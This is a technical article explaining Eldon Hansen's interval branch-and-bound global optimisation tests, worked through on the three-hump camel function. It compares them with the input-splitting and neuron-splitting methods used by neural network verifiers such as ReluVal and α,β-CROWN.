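# Hansen's box exclusion tests and interval Newton, and their counterparts in neural network verification

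## Interval branch and bound, and network verification as a minimisation problem

Global optimisation is the search for the lowest value a function takes anywhere in a region. Ordinary descent methods follow the slope downhill from a starting point, so they can stop at a local minimum without detecting a lower one elsewhere. In 1979 and 1980 the numerical analyst Eldon Hansen published a method that avoids this problem, first for functions of one variable and then for several. It divides the region into boxes and discards or shrinks them by proving that the global minimum cannot lie in the parts removed, so whatever remains must contain it. The proofs use a cutoff against the best value found so far, a monotonicity test, a concavity test and an interval version of Newton's method.

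Neural network verification is a much younger field with a similar task. It aims to prove that a trained network has a given property for every input in a range. For example, it might prove that a collision-avoidance network never advises a turn towards the other aircraft, for any speed and approach angle within stated limits. No number of sample inputs can prove this, so many verifiers cut the input range into boxes and bound the network's output on each, which is nearly what Hansen did. It is less obvious whether they also use Hansen's tests. A test could be missing for mathematical or practical reasons, or because nobody tried it.

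### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of numbers. If a₁ lies in [0, 1] and a₂ lies in [2, 3], then a₂ − a₁ lies in [1, 3], because the smallest difference is 2 − 1 and the largest is 3 − 0. This example comes from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal. Sums work the same way. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints, and an increasing function, such as the exponential, maps endpoints to endpoints.

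A computer must round the lower end of an interval down and the upper end up. With this rounding, the result has the force of a mathematical proof, as Kearfott (1998) stresses in *Interval Analysis*. By contrast, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that many network verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, although the networks themselves run in floating point.

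A box is a product of closed intervals, one for each input variable. An inclusion function F for f maps each box X to an interval F(X) that contains f(x) for every x in X. The easiest way to get one is to replace each operation in the formula for f with its interval version.

The interval F(X) always contains the true range of f on X, but it may be much wider. For example, f(x) = 2x − x has range [0, 1] on [0, 1], since it equals x, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], which is three times as wide. The subtraction treats the two occurrences of x as independent, so it allows the first to be 0 while the second is 1. This is the dependency problem, and it affects nearly every formula in which a variable occurs more than once.

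Smaller boxes reduce the overestimation. On [0, ½] the same formula gives [−½, 1], and on [½, 1] it gives [0, 1½], so the union is [−½, 1½]. With pieces of width h the union is [−h, 1 + h], which approaches the true range as h shrinks. Wang and colleagues prove that for neural networks, too, finitely many bisections bring the computed output range within any chosen tolerance of the true one.

### The branch-and-bound loop

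An algorithm that bounds a function on boxes, discards some of them and splits the others is a branch-and-bound algorithm. The simplest useful version for minimising f over a starting box runs as follows.

1. Put the starting box on a list.
2. Take a box off the list and use the inclusion function to compute a lower bound for f on it.
3. Discard the box if this lower bound exceeds the best known value, meaning the lowest value of f found so far at any actual point.
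4. Otherwise evaluate f at some point of the box, often the midpoint, and update the best known value if the result is lower.
5. Cut the box in two, usually across its longest side, and put both halves on the list.
6. Repeat until every remaining box is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

Step 3 is safe because a box on which f stays above the best known value cannot contain a global minimiser. The function takes that value at some point, so the value is an upper bound on the global minimum.

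A small example shows how the loop can discard one box immediately but split another unnecessarily. Let f(x) = x² − 2x on [0, 4], with its minimum of −1 at x = 1. Evaluating f at 1, the midpoint of [0, 2], brings the best known value to −1. On [3, 4] the interval computation gives [9, 16] − [6, 8] = [1, 10], and since 1 exceeds −1, the loop discards the box. On [2, 3] it gives [4, 9] − [4, 6] = [−2, 5]. The lower bound of −2 is below −1, so the loop has to split this box, although the minimum of f there is 0 and a tighter inclusion function would have let the loop discard it.

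*Interval Analysis* reports that algorithms with only the cutoff test and bisection end with a cluster of tiny boxes around each minimiser, and that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is the reason for the extra tests. Kearfott, in *A Review of Techniques in the Verified Solution of Constrained Global Optimization*, tabulates eleven algorithms by the devices they contain. The early Moore–Skelboe algorithm has no cutoff test, and Ichida's adds only the cutoff test. Hansen's own codes also contain the three devices that rely on derivatives. Derivatives are not essential, though. The same review credits Jansson and Knüppel with good results from a method that has neither a gradient test nor a Newton step, even on functions that are not differentiable. This is relevant to network verification because the most common kind of neural network is not differentiable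 everywhere either.

### A network property as a margin

A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z). In the notation of *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), layer i computes zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where σ is the ReLU. The whole network is then piecewise linear, with kinks where units switch between zero and positive. Because it uses only multiplications, additions and maxima, applying interval arithmetic layer by layer directly gives an inclusion function.

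A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the condition holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A complete verifier also never returns "unknown" and never reports a false violation.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy network for an unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder and the intruder's approach angle y, and its output f(x, y) is a steering angle. The property to prove is that the steering angle stays below 20 for every x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. To turn this into minimisation, subtract the output from the limit:

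m(x, y) = 20 − f(x, y).

The margin function m is positive exactly where the property holds, so the property holds on the whole box if and only if the minimum of m over the box is positive.

The network has two hidden ReLU units, with inputs 2x + 3y and x + y, and its output is the first unit minus the second. On the given box, the inputs range over [11, 27] and [5, 11]. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the output interval is [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22]. This gives a lower bound of −2 on the margin, which doesn't settle whether the margin is always positive. But on this box the network computes x + 2y, which has a true range of [6, 16] and a smallest margin of 4. The interval bound is loose because it treats the two units as independent, as it does the two terms in 2x − x. An output of 22 would require x = 6 and y = 5 in the first unit but x = 4 and y = 1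 in the second.

Bisection fixes this. Cutting the box at y = 3 gives two halves. The half with small angles has outputs in [2, 16], so its margin is at least 4. The other half has outputs in [6, 20], so its margin is at least 0, which proves that its outputs are at most 20 but not that they are below 20. Cutting that half at x = 5 gives two boxes, with outputs of at most 18 and 19. The three boxes cover the region, and each has a margin of at least 1, which completes the proof.

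Verifiers can also tighten the inclusion function. ReluVal carries formulas such as x + 2y through the layers for as long as it can, which gives [6, 16] on the toy network without any cut. A more recent verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the box. A linear function reaches its lowest value on a box at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, compare the amount of computation to that of an ordinary gradient computation. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

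More complex properties take the same form. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) show in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* how to attach a property to the network as extra layers that output a single number. A linear inequality becomes another linear layer, "or" becomes a maximum, and "and" becomes a minimum. For an image classifier, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label.

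### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

Cutting the input box, as above, is input bisection. Verifiers can also split on a neuron, an option Hansen's setting lacks. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on networks that control physical systems, defines this as fixing the state of a chosen ReLU. The natural choice is an unstable neuron, one whose input can be positive or negative within the current box. One subproblem adds the condition that this input is at least zero, the other that it is at most zero. The ReLU is then linear in each subproblem, and the bounds tighten. The resulting pieces of the input region are generally not boxes, which Hansen's tests require, so the comparison with Hansen applies mainly to verifiers that bisect inputs. The toy network has no unstable neuron on its box, so a neuron split could not have helped.

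Input bisection suits networks with few inputs. Halving every side of a box once produces 32 boxes for a network with 5 inputs. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, it produces 2^3,072 boxes, a number with 925 digits. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) gives this exponential growth as the reason many recent verifiers split ReLUs instead. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs but inadequate on large convolutional networks. They add that in a large network the inputs are only a small share of the places where a verifier could split.

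Practice in 2026 follows this division, though not strictly. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT, which came third in that year's competition, bisects inputs on smaller problems and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks. Another entry, CORA, does both at once. Among the benchmarks, the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance have 5 inputs, a set of "two-level lattice" networks has 2, and the networks in a stability problem from control theory (LSNC) have 6. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) bisect inputs for ACAS Xu, LSNC and a set of computer-systems networks with between 1 and 308 inputs, and use ReLU splitting for the image classifiers. So bisection doesn't stop being worthwhile at a fixed number of inputs.

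### What a verifier does not need to find

An optimiser's best known value starts at infinity and falls as the search finds better points. The run ends only once it has determined the minimum and, in Hansen's method, where the function attains it. A verifier only needs to compare the smallest margin with a fixed threshold of 0, so it doesn't need the margin's exact value. Bunel and colleagues turn the optimiser into a verifier by setting the best known value to 0 at the start. The search then discards any box whose margin has a positive lower bound and ends if it finds a point with a negative margin, which is a counterexample.

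Turning a verifier back into an optimiser takes more work. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, consider questions such as how far a small camera error could turn a car's steering wheel. A verifier can check whether the turn stays below 20 degrees, then below 10, then below 15, but each call searches much of the same region again. They instead built the optimisation into an existing verifier, which ran faster than the repeated calls. α,β-CROWN now has a minimisation mode too, so verifiers and optimisers differ more in the problems they solve than in the methods they use.

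Which boxes can be discarded depends on whether the goal is to find the global minimum or only its sign. An optimiser may discard a box that cannot contain the global minimiser, even if the function is negative throughout it. In a verifier, every point in such a box is a counterexample, but discarding the box is still sound if the true global minimum survives in another box, because the sign of that minimum determines whether the property holds. Hansen's tests are therefore valid in a verifier, but whether they save any work there depends heavily on the fixed threshold.

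A step in a verifier counts here as a counterpart of one of Hansen's tests if it removes part of the input region by the same inference. Using derivatives is not enough. ReluVal uses gradients to judge which input has the most influence on the output, and bisects that input. α,β-CROWN often splits the coordinate with the largest product of slope and width, and Kearfott's review reports much the same rule from Ratz's work on interval optimisation. These rules are not counterparts of Hansen's tests, because they only choose where to split the region. That choice affects how long the search takes but does not itself remove any of the region.

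The toy network illustrates a step that does qualify. Its margin decreases with y throughout the box, so the minimum lies on the face y = 5 and the rest of the box can be discarded. On that face, plain interval arithmetic bounds the output above by 18, which proves the property without bisection.

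## Hansen's 1980 algorithm, worked on the three-hump camel function

The three-hump camel function is a small test problem with one global minimum and two other minima where a descent method can get stuck:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁² − 1.05x₁⁴ + x₁⁶/6 − x₁x₂ + x₂².

The function's global minimum is 0, at the origin. Its other two minima lie near (1.75, 0.87) and (−1.75, −0.87), where f is about 0.30. A saddle point lies between each of them and the origin, near (1.07, 0.535) and (−1.07, −0.535), where the function is level but rises in some directions and falls in others. Hansen (1980) used this function in *Global Optimization Using Interval Analysis* to illustrate the method for several variables, and the function is simple enough to check by hand.

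The method uses first and second derivatives. Here the first derivatives are

g₁ = 4x₁ − 4.2x₁³ + x₁⁵ − x₂ and g₂ = 2x₂ − x₁,

and the second derivatives are

h₁₁ = 4 − 12.6x₁² + 5x₁⁴, h₂₂ = 2 and h₁₂ = −1.

A stationary point is one where every first derivative is zero. The camel function has five: the three minima and the two saddle points.

Hansen assumes that the second derivatives exist and are continuous, and that f has only finitely many global minimisers. Used alone, the interval Newton step would find every stationary point, including those that are not global minimisers. The cutoff alone would find the global minimum, but slowly. The other two parts of the algorithm, the monotonicity and concavity tests, only speed up convergence.

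In their 2004 textbook *Global Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, which shares the paper's title, Hansen and Walster credit the 1980 paper with introducing the cutoff, the monotonicity test and the concavity test. The interval Newton method is older. Ramon Moore published the first version in 1966, and in 1968 Götz Alefeld described a practical version that divides by intervals containing zero. Who introduced the cutoff is less clear. Kearfott associates the midpoint test with an algorithm "attributed to Ichida", which Ichida and Fujii published in 1979. But the algorithm in Hansen's 1979 paper on functions of one variable also deleted points by comparing them with the best known value, so the publication years don't settle who was first.

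### The best known value

The algorithm evaluates f at the centre of the initial box and of each new box to update the best known value. It uses interval arithmetic even at these single points. For example, with five significant digits, f(0.5, 0.5) gives [0.43697, 0.43699], and the algorithm records the upper end. The recorded value may be slightly too high, but it can never be below the true minimum, so rounding cannot cause the cutoff to delete a global minimiser.

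The cutoff test in the basic branch-and-bound loop can work very poorly on large boxes. For the box [2, 3] × [0, 1], evaluating the formula term by term gives a lower bound of about −69.4, although f is never below 0.86 there. The bound is loose because x₁ occurs in several terms, which is known as the dependency problem.

In its main loop, the 1980 algorithm applies the cutoff through Taylor expansions instead of this simple test. The expansions can remove part of a box as well as all of it. The algorithm evaluates f over whole boxes only near the end, when the boxes are small.

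Hansen also describes a variant for users who want the minimum value but not its location. It deletes every point where f exceeds the best known value minus a tolerance ε. Eventually it deletes the whole initial box, including the minimiser, which proves that the minimum is no more than ε below the best known value.

### Cutting part of a box with a Taylor expansion

The simpler of the two expansions is linear. It needs only first derivatives, and Hansen proposes it for functions that are continuously differentiable once but not twice. Let c be the centre of a box, let y be any other point in it, and write t₁ = y₁ − c₁ and t₂ = y₂ − c₂. If G₁ and G₂ are intervals containing the two first derivatives throughout the box, then

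f(y) lies in f(c) + t₁G₁ + t₂G₂.

If even the lower end of this interval exceeds the best known value, y cannot be a global minimiser.

The small box [0.9, 1.1] × [0.4, 0.6] is close to a saddle point. At its centre, f is about 0.867. Over the box, g₁ lies in about [−2.00, 2.55] and g₂ in [−0.3, 0.3]. Neither coordinate can move more than 0.1 from the centre, so f can fall by at most 0.255 + 0.03 and stays above 0.58. If the best known value is 0.2, the algorithm can delete the whole box. Evaluating f term by term gives a lower bound of only −0.33, which is too low to justify deleting it.

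On a larger box, the expansion may rule out some points but not others. We can find which values of x₁ it rules out by keeping t₁ as an unknown and replacing t₂ with its whole range. This gives an inequality A + Bt₁ ≤ 0, where A and B are intervals, that every point worth keeping must satisfy. If A is positive and B contains both positive and negative numbers, the inequality fails near the centre but may hold further away. Removing the values where it fails can then leave a gap in the middle of the box.

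The quadratic step uses second derivatives as well:

f(y) = f(c) + t₁g₁(c) + t₂g₂(c) + ½(h₁₁t₁² + 2h₁₂t₁t₂ + h₂₂t₂²).

The first derivatives are now numbers computed at the centre, and only the second derivatives need to be intervals. Hansen expands f in one variable at a time, so some arguments of the second derivatives can be fixed numbers instead of intervals. This generally narrows the intervals but makes no difference for the camel function, because h₁₁ depends only on x₁ and the other second derivatives are constant.

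Consider the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] with a best known value of 0.2. The centre is (0.5, 0.5), where f is 0.43698, g₁ is 1.00625 and g₂ is 0.5. Over the box, term-by-term evaluation puts h₁₁ in [−8.6, 9]. Replacing t₂ by [−0.5, 0.5] gives the condition for keeping a value of x₁:

A + Bt₁ + Ct₁² ≤ 0,

with A = [−0.013, 0.737], B = [0.506, 1.506] and C = [−4.3, 4.5].

The algorithm can delete a value of t₁ only if the left side is positive for every choice of numbers from A, B and C. For positive t₁, the minimum of the left side over these choices is −0.013 + 0.506t₁ − 4.3t₁². This is positive only when t₁ is between about 0.038 and 0.080, so the step removes the strip where x₁ is between about 0.538 and 0.580. For negative t₁, the minimum is always negative, so the step removes nothing there.

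That is a small cut, but it grows quickly as the best known value falls. Repeating the calculation with other values gives:

| Best known value | Strip of x₁ removed from [0, 1] | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.538 to 0.580 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.450 to 0.713 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.403 to 0.775 | 0.37 |

The linear expansion removes nothing from this box, even with a best known value of 0. The expansion's interval for g₂ is [−1, 2], so moving x₂ by half a unit could lower the bound from 0.437 to −0.563, which is below 0. In Hansen's experiments on problems with few variables, the linear method was less efficient than the quadratic one, but the comparison for many variables remained open.

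The same procedure applies to x₂. Here the coefficient of t₂² is 1, so the solution is a single interval, approximately [−1.26, 1.66] for x₂. This interval contains all of [0, 1], so the step removes nothing.

The 1980 paper lists formulas for the solution of A + Bt + Ct² ≤ 0 in each case. Hansen and Walster later reported errors in this list for the case where the lower endpoint of A is zero, though the analysis behind it was correct.

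### The monotonicity test

If f increases with x₂ throughout a box, then reducing x₂ from any point in the box lowers f. This is true even on the lower face, if the initial box continues below it. No point of the box can then be a global minimiser, so the algorithm can delete the whole box.

On [0, 1] × [2, 3], for example, g₂ lies in [4, 6] − [0, 1] = [3, 6], which is strictly positive, so the algorithm deletes the box. A simple cutoff would not have deleted it, because term-by-term evaluation gives a lower bound of −0.05 for f on the box, although the true minimum there is about 3.12.

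On [2, 3] × [0, 1], g₂ lies in [0, 2] − [2, 3] = [−3, 0] and is zero at the corner (2, 1). Increasing x₂ never raises f, so the lowest value in the box occurs on the face x₂ = 1. The sign of g₂ alone cannot rule out a minimiser on that face, so the algorithm replaces the box with the face [2, 3] × {1} instead of deleting it.

If a non-strict derivative sign were enough to delete an interval, the algorithm could lose a minimiser. Suppose it is minimising x² on [−1, 1] and cuts the interval at 0. The derivative lies in [−2, 0] on the left half and in [0, 2] on the right half, so this rule would delete both halves, including the minimiser at 0. Collapsing each half to the endpoint with the lower function value keeps the minimiser.

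Collapsing a box to a face doesn't lose a minimiser elsewhere in the box either. If there were one, f would be constant along the line from it to the face, which would give infinitely many minimisers, and Hansen assumes there are finitely many. Without that assumption, the face would still contain a point with the same value, but the algorithm might not find every minimiser. This matters for functions with flat regions, which ReLU networks often have.

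If the test reduces every coordinate to a single value, one point remains. The algorithm evaluates f there and, if the result is no worse than the best known value, updates that value and stores the point.

How much the test deletes also depends on the formula for the derivative. For [2, 3] × [0, 1], the formula for g₁ above gives [−74.4, 221.4], which does not determine its sign. Hansen and Walster write the same derivative as

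g₁ = x₁[(x₁² − 2.1)² − 0.41] − x₂.

This gives [5.4, 141.6], the exact range on this box. Since g₁ is strictly positive, the test can delete the whole box if the initial box extends to the left of x₁ = 2. With the original formula, the algorithm could only collapse the box to a face.

By 2004, Hansen and Walster preferred a step called hull consistency, which can shrink a box even if no derivative has a fixed sign. They illustrate it on the camel function over [3, 4] × [1.9, 142], where the intervals for both g₁ and g₂ contain zero. At a stationary point, g₁ = 0, so 4x₁ = x₂ − x₁³(x₁² − 4.2). Evaluating the right side over the box shows that x₁ can be at most 3.1. Setting g₂ = 0 gives x₂ = x₁/2, so x₂ must lie in [1.5, 1.55]. This interval does not overlap [1.9, 142], so the box contains no stationary point. Hull consistency takes about as much computation as evaluating the gradient.

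### The concavity test

The function f cannot curve downwards along any coordinate direction at a minimum inside the region, so h₁₁ and h₂₂ must both be zero or positive there. If either is negative throughout a box, the box cannot contain such a minimum. Hansen calls this a test for convexity because it deletes boxes on which f is nowhere convex.

Let x₁ lie in [1, 1.1], with any range for x₂. The paper gives [−5.196, −2.55] for h₁₁ on this box. The result comes from the nested form

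h₁₁ = 4 + x₁²(5x₁² − 12.6).

Here x₁² lies in [1, 1.21], so the bracket lies in [−7.6, −6.55]. The product lies in [−9.196, −6.55], and adding 4 gives the paper's interval. Evaluating 4 − 12.6x₁² + 5x₁⁴ term by term gives [−6.246, −1.2795], which is about twice as wide. The true range is [−3.926, −3.6]. All three intervals are negative, so the test deletes the box whichever is used, but on a larger box the result could depend on the choice.

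This box can contain the saddle point near (1.07, 0.535). The Newton step cannot delete a saddle point, because the gradient is zero there, but the concavity test can. The concavity test has no effect near a minimum. For the camel function, h₁₁ is negative only when |x₁| is between about 0.61 and 1.465, and none of the three minima is in this range. The other diagonal derivative, h₂₂, is always 2, so the test can never use it to delete a box.

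A stronger test would use the whole Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At an interior minimum, f cannot curve downwards in any direction, including diagonal ones. For the camel function, this would extend the range only slightly, to between about 0.564 and 1.484. Hansen and Walster mention such conditions but think the extra effort is probably not worthwhile. Kearfott is more interested in improving the test and describes a theorem that would allow a sharper version.

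The concavity test takes some extra computation because it needs bounds on the diagonal second derivatives over the whole box. Hansen's one-variable-at-a-time expansion fixes some of the arguments of the second derivatives, so the algorithm has to compute most of the diagonal again. It can skip this work on any sub-box of a box where all the diagonal derivatives are already known to be positive.

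### The interval Newton step

Ordinary Newton's method looks for a stationary point by replacing the gradient with a linear approximation and finding where that approximation is zero. The interval version replaces the gradient with a family of linear functions, chosen so that every stationary point in the box is a zero of at least one of them.

Let c be the centre, and let J be the matrix of second derivatives, each replaced by an interval containing its values over the box. If y is a stationary point in the box, the mean value theorem gives

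g(c) + M(y − c) = 0

for some matrix M whose entries lie in the intervals of J. The step computes a box that contains every solution y for every such M. Any part of the original box outside it contains no stationary point.

The equations generally mix several unknowns, which makes the bounds loose. The algorithm therefore preconditions them by multiplying them by B, an approximate inverse of the matrix formed from the midpoints of J. If the box is small, BJ is close to the identity matrix, so each equation mostly concerns one unknown. An approximate inverse is enough because multiplying both sides of an equation by any matrix preserves its solutions. Arnold Neumaier writes in his review of Hansen's 1992 book *Global Optimization Using Interval Analysis* that the need for an explicit inverse limits the method to problems with several hundred variables.

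The algorithm then takes each coordinate in turn, solves one equation for it using the current intervals for the others, and intersects the result with that coordinate's current interval. It uses each improved interval immediately in the remaining equations, as in the Gauss–Seidel method for ordinary linear systems.

This can be very effective near a minimum. For the box [−0.1, 0.2] × [−0.1, 0.2], the gradient at the centre (0.05, 0.05) is about (0.1495, 0.05), and h₁₁ lies in [3.496, 4.008] over the box. After preconditioning, the coefficient of y₁ − 0.05 in the first equation lies in about [0.92, 1.08], and the coefficient of y₂ − 0.05 is practically zero. Solving both equations gives a new box of about [−0.0083, 0.0003] × [−0.0042, 0.0005]. One step has reduced the length of the sides from 0.3 to less than 0.01.

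The result also proves that a stationary point exists. Ratz's *New Results on Gap-Treating Techniques in Extended Interval Newton Gauss-Seidel Steps* lists three properties of the step: it keeps every zero of the gradient; if the new box is empty, the old one contained no zero; and if the new box lies strictly inside the old one, the old one contained exactly one zero. In this example, that zero is the origin.

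On a larger box, a coefficient in BJ may be an interval that contains zero, and solving for a coordinate then means dividing by it. Ratz illustrates this case in one variable with two lines through the point (c, f′(c)), whose slopes are the smallest and largest that f′ can have in the interval. If both slopes are positive, every zero of f′ must lie between the points where the lines cross the axis. If one slope is negative and the other positive, the lines cross the axis on opposite sides of c, and the zeros can lie only beyond the crossings. The step then removes the gap between the crossings, where f′ cannot change fast enough from its value at c to reach zero.

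### Two cuts on one box

The Newton step on [0, 1] × [0, 1] produces such a gap. The midpoint of h₁₁'s interval [−8.6, 9] is 0.2, so the midpoint matrix has rows (0.2, −1) and (−1, 2). Its inverse has rows of about (−3.333, −1.667) and (−1.667, −0.333). Multiplying by this inverse gives the equations

−4.1875 + [−28.33, 30.33](y₁ − 0.5) = 0,

−1.844 + [−14.67, 14.67](y₁ − 0.5) + (y₂ − 0.5) = 0.

The algorithm solves the second equation first, because its coefficient of y₂ does not contain zero and the solution is therefore a single interval. That interval is about [−4.99, 9.68], which contains [0, 1], so this step does not shrink [0, 1].

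In the first equation, the slope times (y₁ − 0.5) must equal 4.1875. A positive slope is at most 30.33, so y₁ − 0.5 must be at least about 0.138. A negative slope is at least −28.33, so y₁ − 0.5 must be at most about −0.148. With outward rounding, x₁ must therefore lie in [0, 0.35223] or [0.63803, 1].

The quadratic step removed the strip from 0.538 to 0.580, which lies inside this gap. So with a best known value of 0.2, the two cuts leave the boxes [0, 0.35223] × [0, 1] and [0.63803, 1] × [0, 1].

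The paper prints a larger cut, leaving [0, 0.35223] and [0.92555, 1]. Its quadratic step contains two errors. The constants correspond to a best known value of 0.1 instead of the stated 0.2, and the solutions for x₁ − 0.5 are twice their correct values. The printed cut happens to lose no minimiser, because f is above 0.2 everywhere in the removed strip. The Newton cut is correct.

After cutting the right-hand box at x₂ = 0.5, the algorithm can delete both halves with the monotonicity test. On the lower half, the factored formula for g₁ gives a lower bound just above 0.01, so f always increases with x₁ and the test deletes this half. On the upper half, g₂ lies in [0, 1.362], so the test first collapses this half to the face x₂ = 0.5. On that face g₁ is again at least 0.01, so the test deletes the face too. These deletions assume that the right-hand box is well inside the initial box. They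 leave the left-hand box, which contains the global minimiser at the origin.

### Points on the boundary of the initial box

The Newton step and the concavity test rely on properties of a minimum in the interior of the search region. A minimum on the boundary may lack these properties, because the function may keep decreasing beyond the boundary.

Suppose the initial box is [2, 3] × [0, 1]. The minimum of f over this box is about 0.867, at the corner (2, 1). The gradient there is (5.4, 0), and the box contains no stationary points. If the Newton step were allowed to delete boundary points, it could correctly rule out stationary points in the box and delete the corner where the minimum lies.

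The concavity test has the same problem on the initial box [1, 1.1] × [0, 1]. The second derivative h₁₁ is negative throughout the box, but f reaches its minimum over the box at (1, 0.5), on the left edge. A negative h₁₁ only proves that the minimum cannot lie strictly between the left and right edges.

The cutoff is safe everywhere because it compares values of f and doesn't depend on the gradient at a minimum. The monotonicity test is safe if it collapses a box to a face when that face lies on the boundary. With [2, 3] × [0, 1] as the initial box, the test uses the sign of g₂ to set x₂ = 1 and the sign of g₁, taken from the factored formula, to set x₁ = 2. This gives the corner (2, 1) directly.

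Hansen's deletion rule is slightly more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose [0, 1] × [2, 3] is part of an initial box that has the same range of x₁ and extends below x₂ = 2. The algorithm keeps the points (0, 2) and (1, 2) because they lie on the side edges of the initial box. But g₂ is positive at both points, so moving down the edge lowers f, and neither point can be a minimiser.

Hansen considers several ways to protect the boundary during the concavity test and the Newton step. One is to keep the smallest box that contains the new box and all the boundary points in the old one. If the old box touches the boundary along one face only, the concavity test can reduce it to that face. If it includes a corner of the initial box, the smallest such box may be the whole old box, and the algorithm then skips the test. Another way is to treat each face of the initial box as a separate problem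 with one variable fixed, so that the Newton step can remove points within the face. But the edges of each face also need separate treatment, and so on down to the corners. With n variables there are 2ⁿ corners, so Hansen generally advises against this.

### The order of the steps

The algorithm keeps a list of boxes and repeats the following steps:

1. Take the box that has been on the list longest.
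2. Apply the monotonicity test, and delete the box or collapse it to a face if possible.
3. Apply the concavity test.
4. Apply the quadratic step to the coordinates for which it gives a single interval.
5. Apply the Newton step to the coordinates for which it gives a single interval.
6. Apply the quadratic step to the remaining coordinates.
7. Apply the Newton step to the remaining coordinates.
8. If the steps have found gaps, use the largest one, or at most the largest few, to split the box.
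9. If there is no gap and the width is still more than about three quarters of what it was, cut the box in half across its widest side.
10. Evaluate f at the centre of each resulting box, update the best known value, and return the boxes to the list.

Steps 4 to 7 alternate between two methods because a shortened interval can be used immediately. For instance, if the quadratic step shortens the range of x₂, the Newton step can use the shorter range when solving for x₁. A gap splits the range into two pieces, and using both would mean solving the remaining equations twice, so the algorithm treats the coordinate as one interval until the end of the pass.

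Using every gap would also create too many boxes. If each of n coordinates had a gap, there would be 2ⁿ boxes, or 1,024 with ten variables. Ratz studies an alternative that splits the box as soon as it finds a gap, puts one piece aside and continues with the other. This uses every gap but produces at most n + 1 boxes.

The rule for choosing a box in step 1 changed later. Kearfott reports that Hansen's actual codes take the box with the smallest lower bound for f. Hansen and Walster prefer this rule because it tends to lower the best known value sooner, which makes the cutoff more effective.

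When all the remaining boxes are small enough, the algorithm evaluates f over each one to get a lower bound on f in that box. The smallest of these is a lower bound for the global minimum, and the lowest value of f found so far is an upper bound. If these bounds aren't accurate enough, the algorithm processes the boxes further. Hansen had not proved that the method always converges, but whenever it stops, the bounds are certain to be correct.

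### The full runs

Hansen ran the algorithm on the camel function with the initial box [−2, 4] × [−2, 4], which contains all five stationary points. He assumed that the global minimum was inside the box, so the boundary needed no special treatment. The tolerances were 10⁻⁴.

After 8 steps, or passes through the loop, there were six boxes on the list. After 15 there was one, still too wide, and the sixteenth step reduced it to the required size. The centre of the final box was within 3.85 × 10⁻⁶ of the minimiser in x₁ and within 1.93 × 10⁻⁶ in x₂. The bounds on the minimum value were −1.24 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.12 × 10⁻¹⁰. These results are much more accurate than the tolerances required, which Hansen attributes to the rapid convergence of the Newton step. The function f is also almost flat near a minimum, so a small error in position has little effect on its value.

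A second run started from a box 2 × 10⁶ wide and took 46 steps. The box was more than 300,000 times as wide as in the first run, but the number of steps less than tripled. Bisection alone would need about 18 halvings of each side to reduce the box to the first run's starting width.

These are the only full runs in the paper, which describes them as typical of its two- and three-dimensional problems. Later results were less uniform. Hansen and Walster cite experiments from 1985 in which widening the initial boxes by an average factor of about 910,000 increased the running time by an average factor of only 4.4, but by a factor of 265 for one problem.

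## How much each test saved on optimisation test problems

Hansen's two runs on the camel function used all the tests together, so they don't show how much each one contributed. Later researchers ran similar algorithms with some tests switched off. Their results give a first idea of what a network verifier might lose by leaving a test out.

### The cutoff and monotonicity tests

In *The impact of accelerating tools on the interval subdivision algorithm*, Csendes and Pintér (1993) ran the Moore–Skelboe algorithm, which always splits the box with the smallest lower bound, on standard test problems with and without the cutoff and monotonicity tests. With the monotonicity test, an interval method completely solved all the standard problems for the first time. On some problems it was also more efficient than the best conventional methods, which give no guarantee. Part of the improvement came from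 another change, which let the program keep as many boxes as the computer's memory would hold.

The cutoff test saves memory in this algorithm, but not work. Csendes and Ratz (1997), in *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization*, note that it has no effect on convergence and can only shorten the list. This is because the algorithm always splits the box with the lowest lower bound next. Some box on the list always contains a global minimiser, and its lower bound is at most the global minimum. Any box that the cutoff would delete has a lower bound above the global minimum, so the algorithm would never split it anyway. Hansen's 1980 algorithm splits the oldest box first, so the cutoff also saves work there.

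The monotonicity test can delete boxes from the front of the list, such as the camel function's box [0, 1] × [2, 3], which a Moore–Skelboe search would otherwise split early because its lower bound is loose. Csendes and Ratz kept both tests in all their experiments and thought skipping them "would not make sense", since the tests need no additional information about the problem. They left out the Newton step because it needs second derivatives.

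### All four tests together

Pál and Csendes (2008), in *INTLAB implementation of an interval global optimization algorithm*, combined the cutoff, monotonicity and concavity tests with the Newton step. INTLAB is a MATLAB toolbox for interval arithmetic. Their program splits each box into three pieces and applies the monotonicity test and the cutoff to each piece. If exactly one piece survives, the program tries the concavity test on it and then the Newton step. If two or three survive, the program puts them back on the list without trying either.

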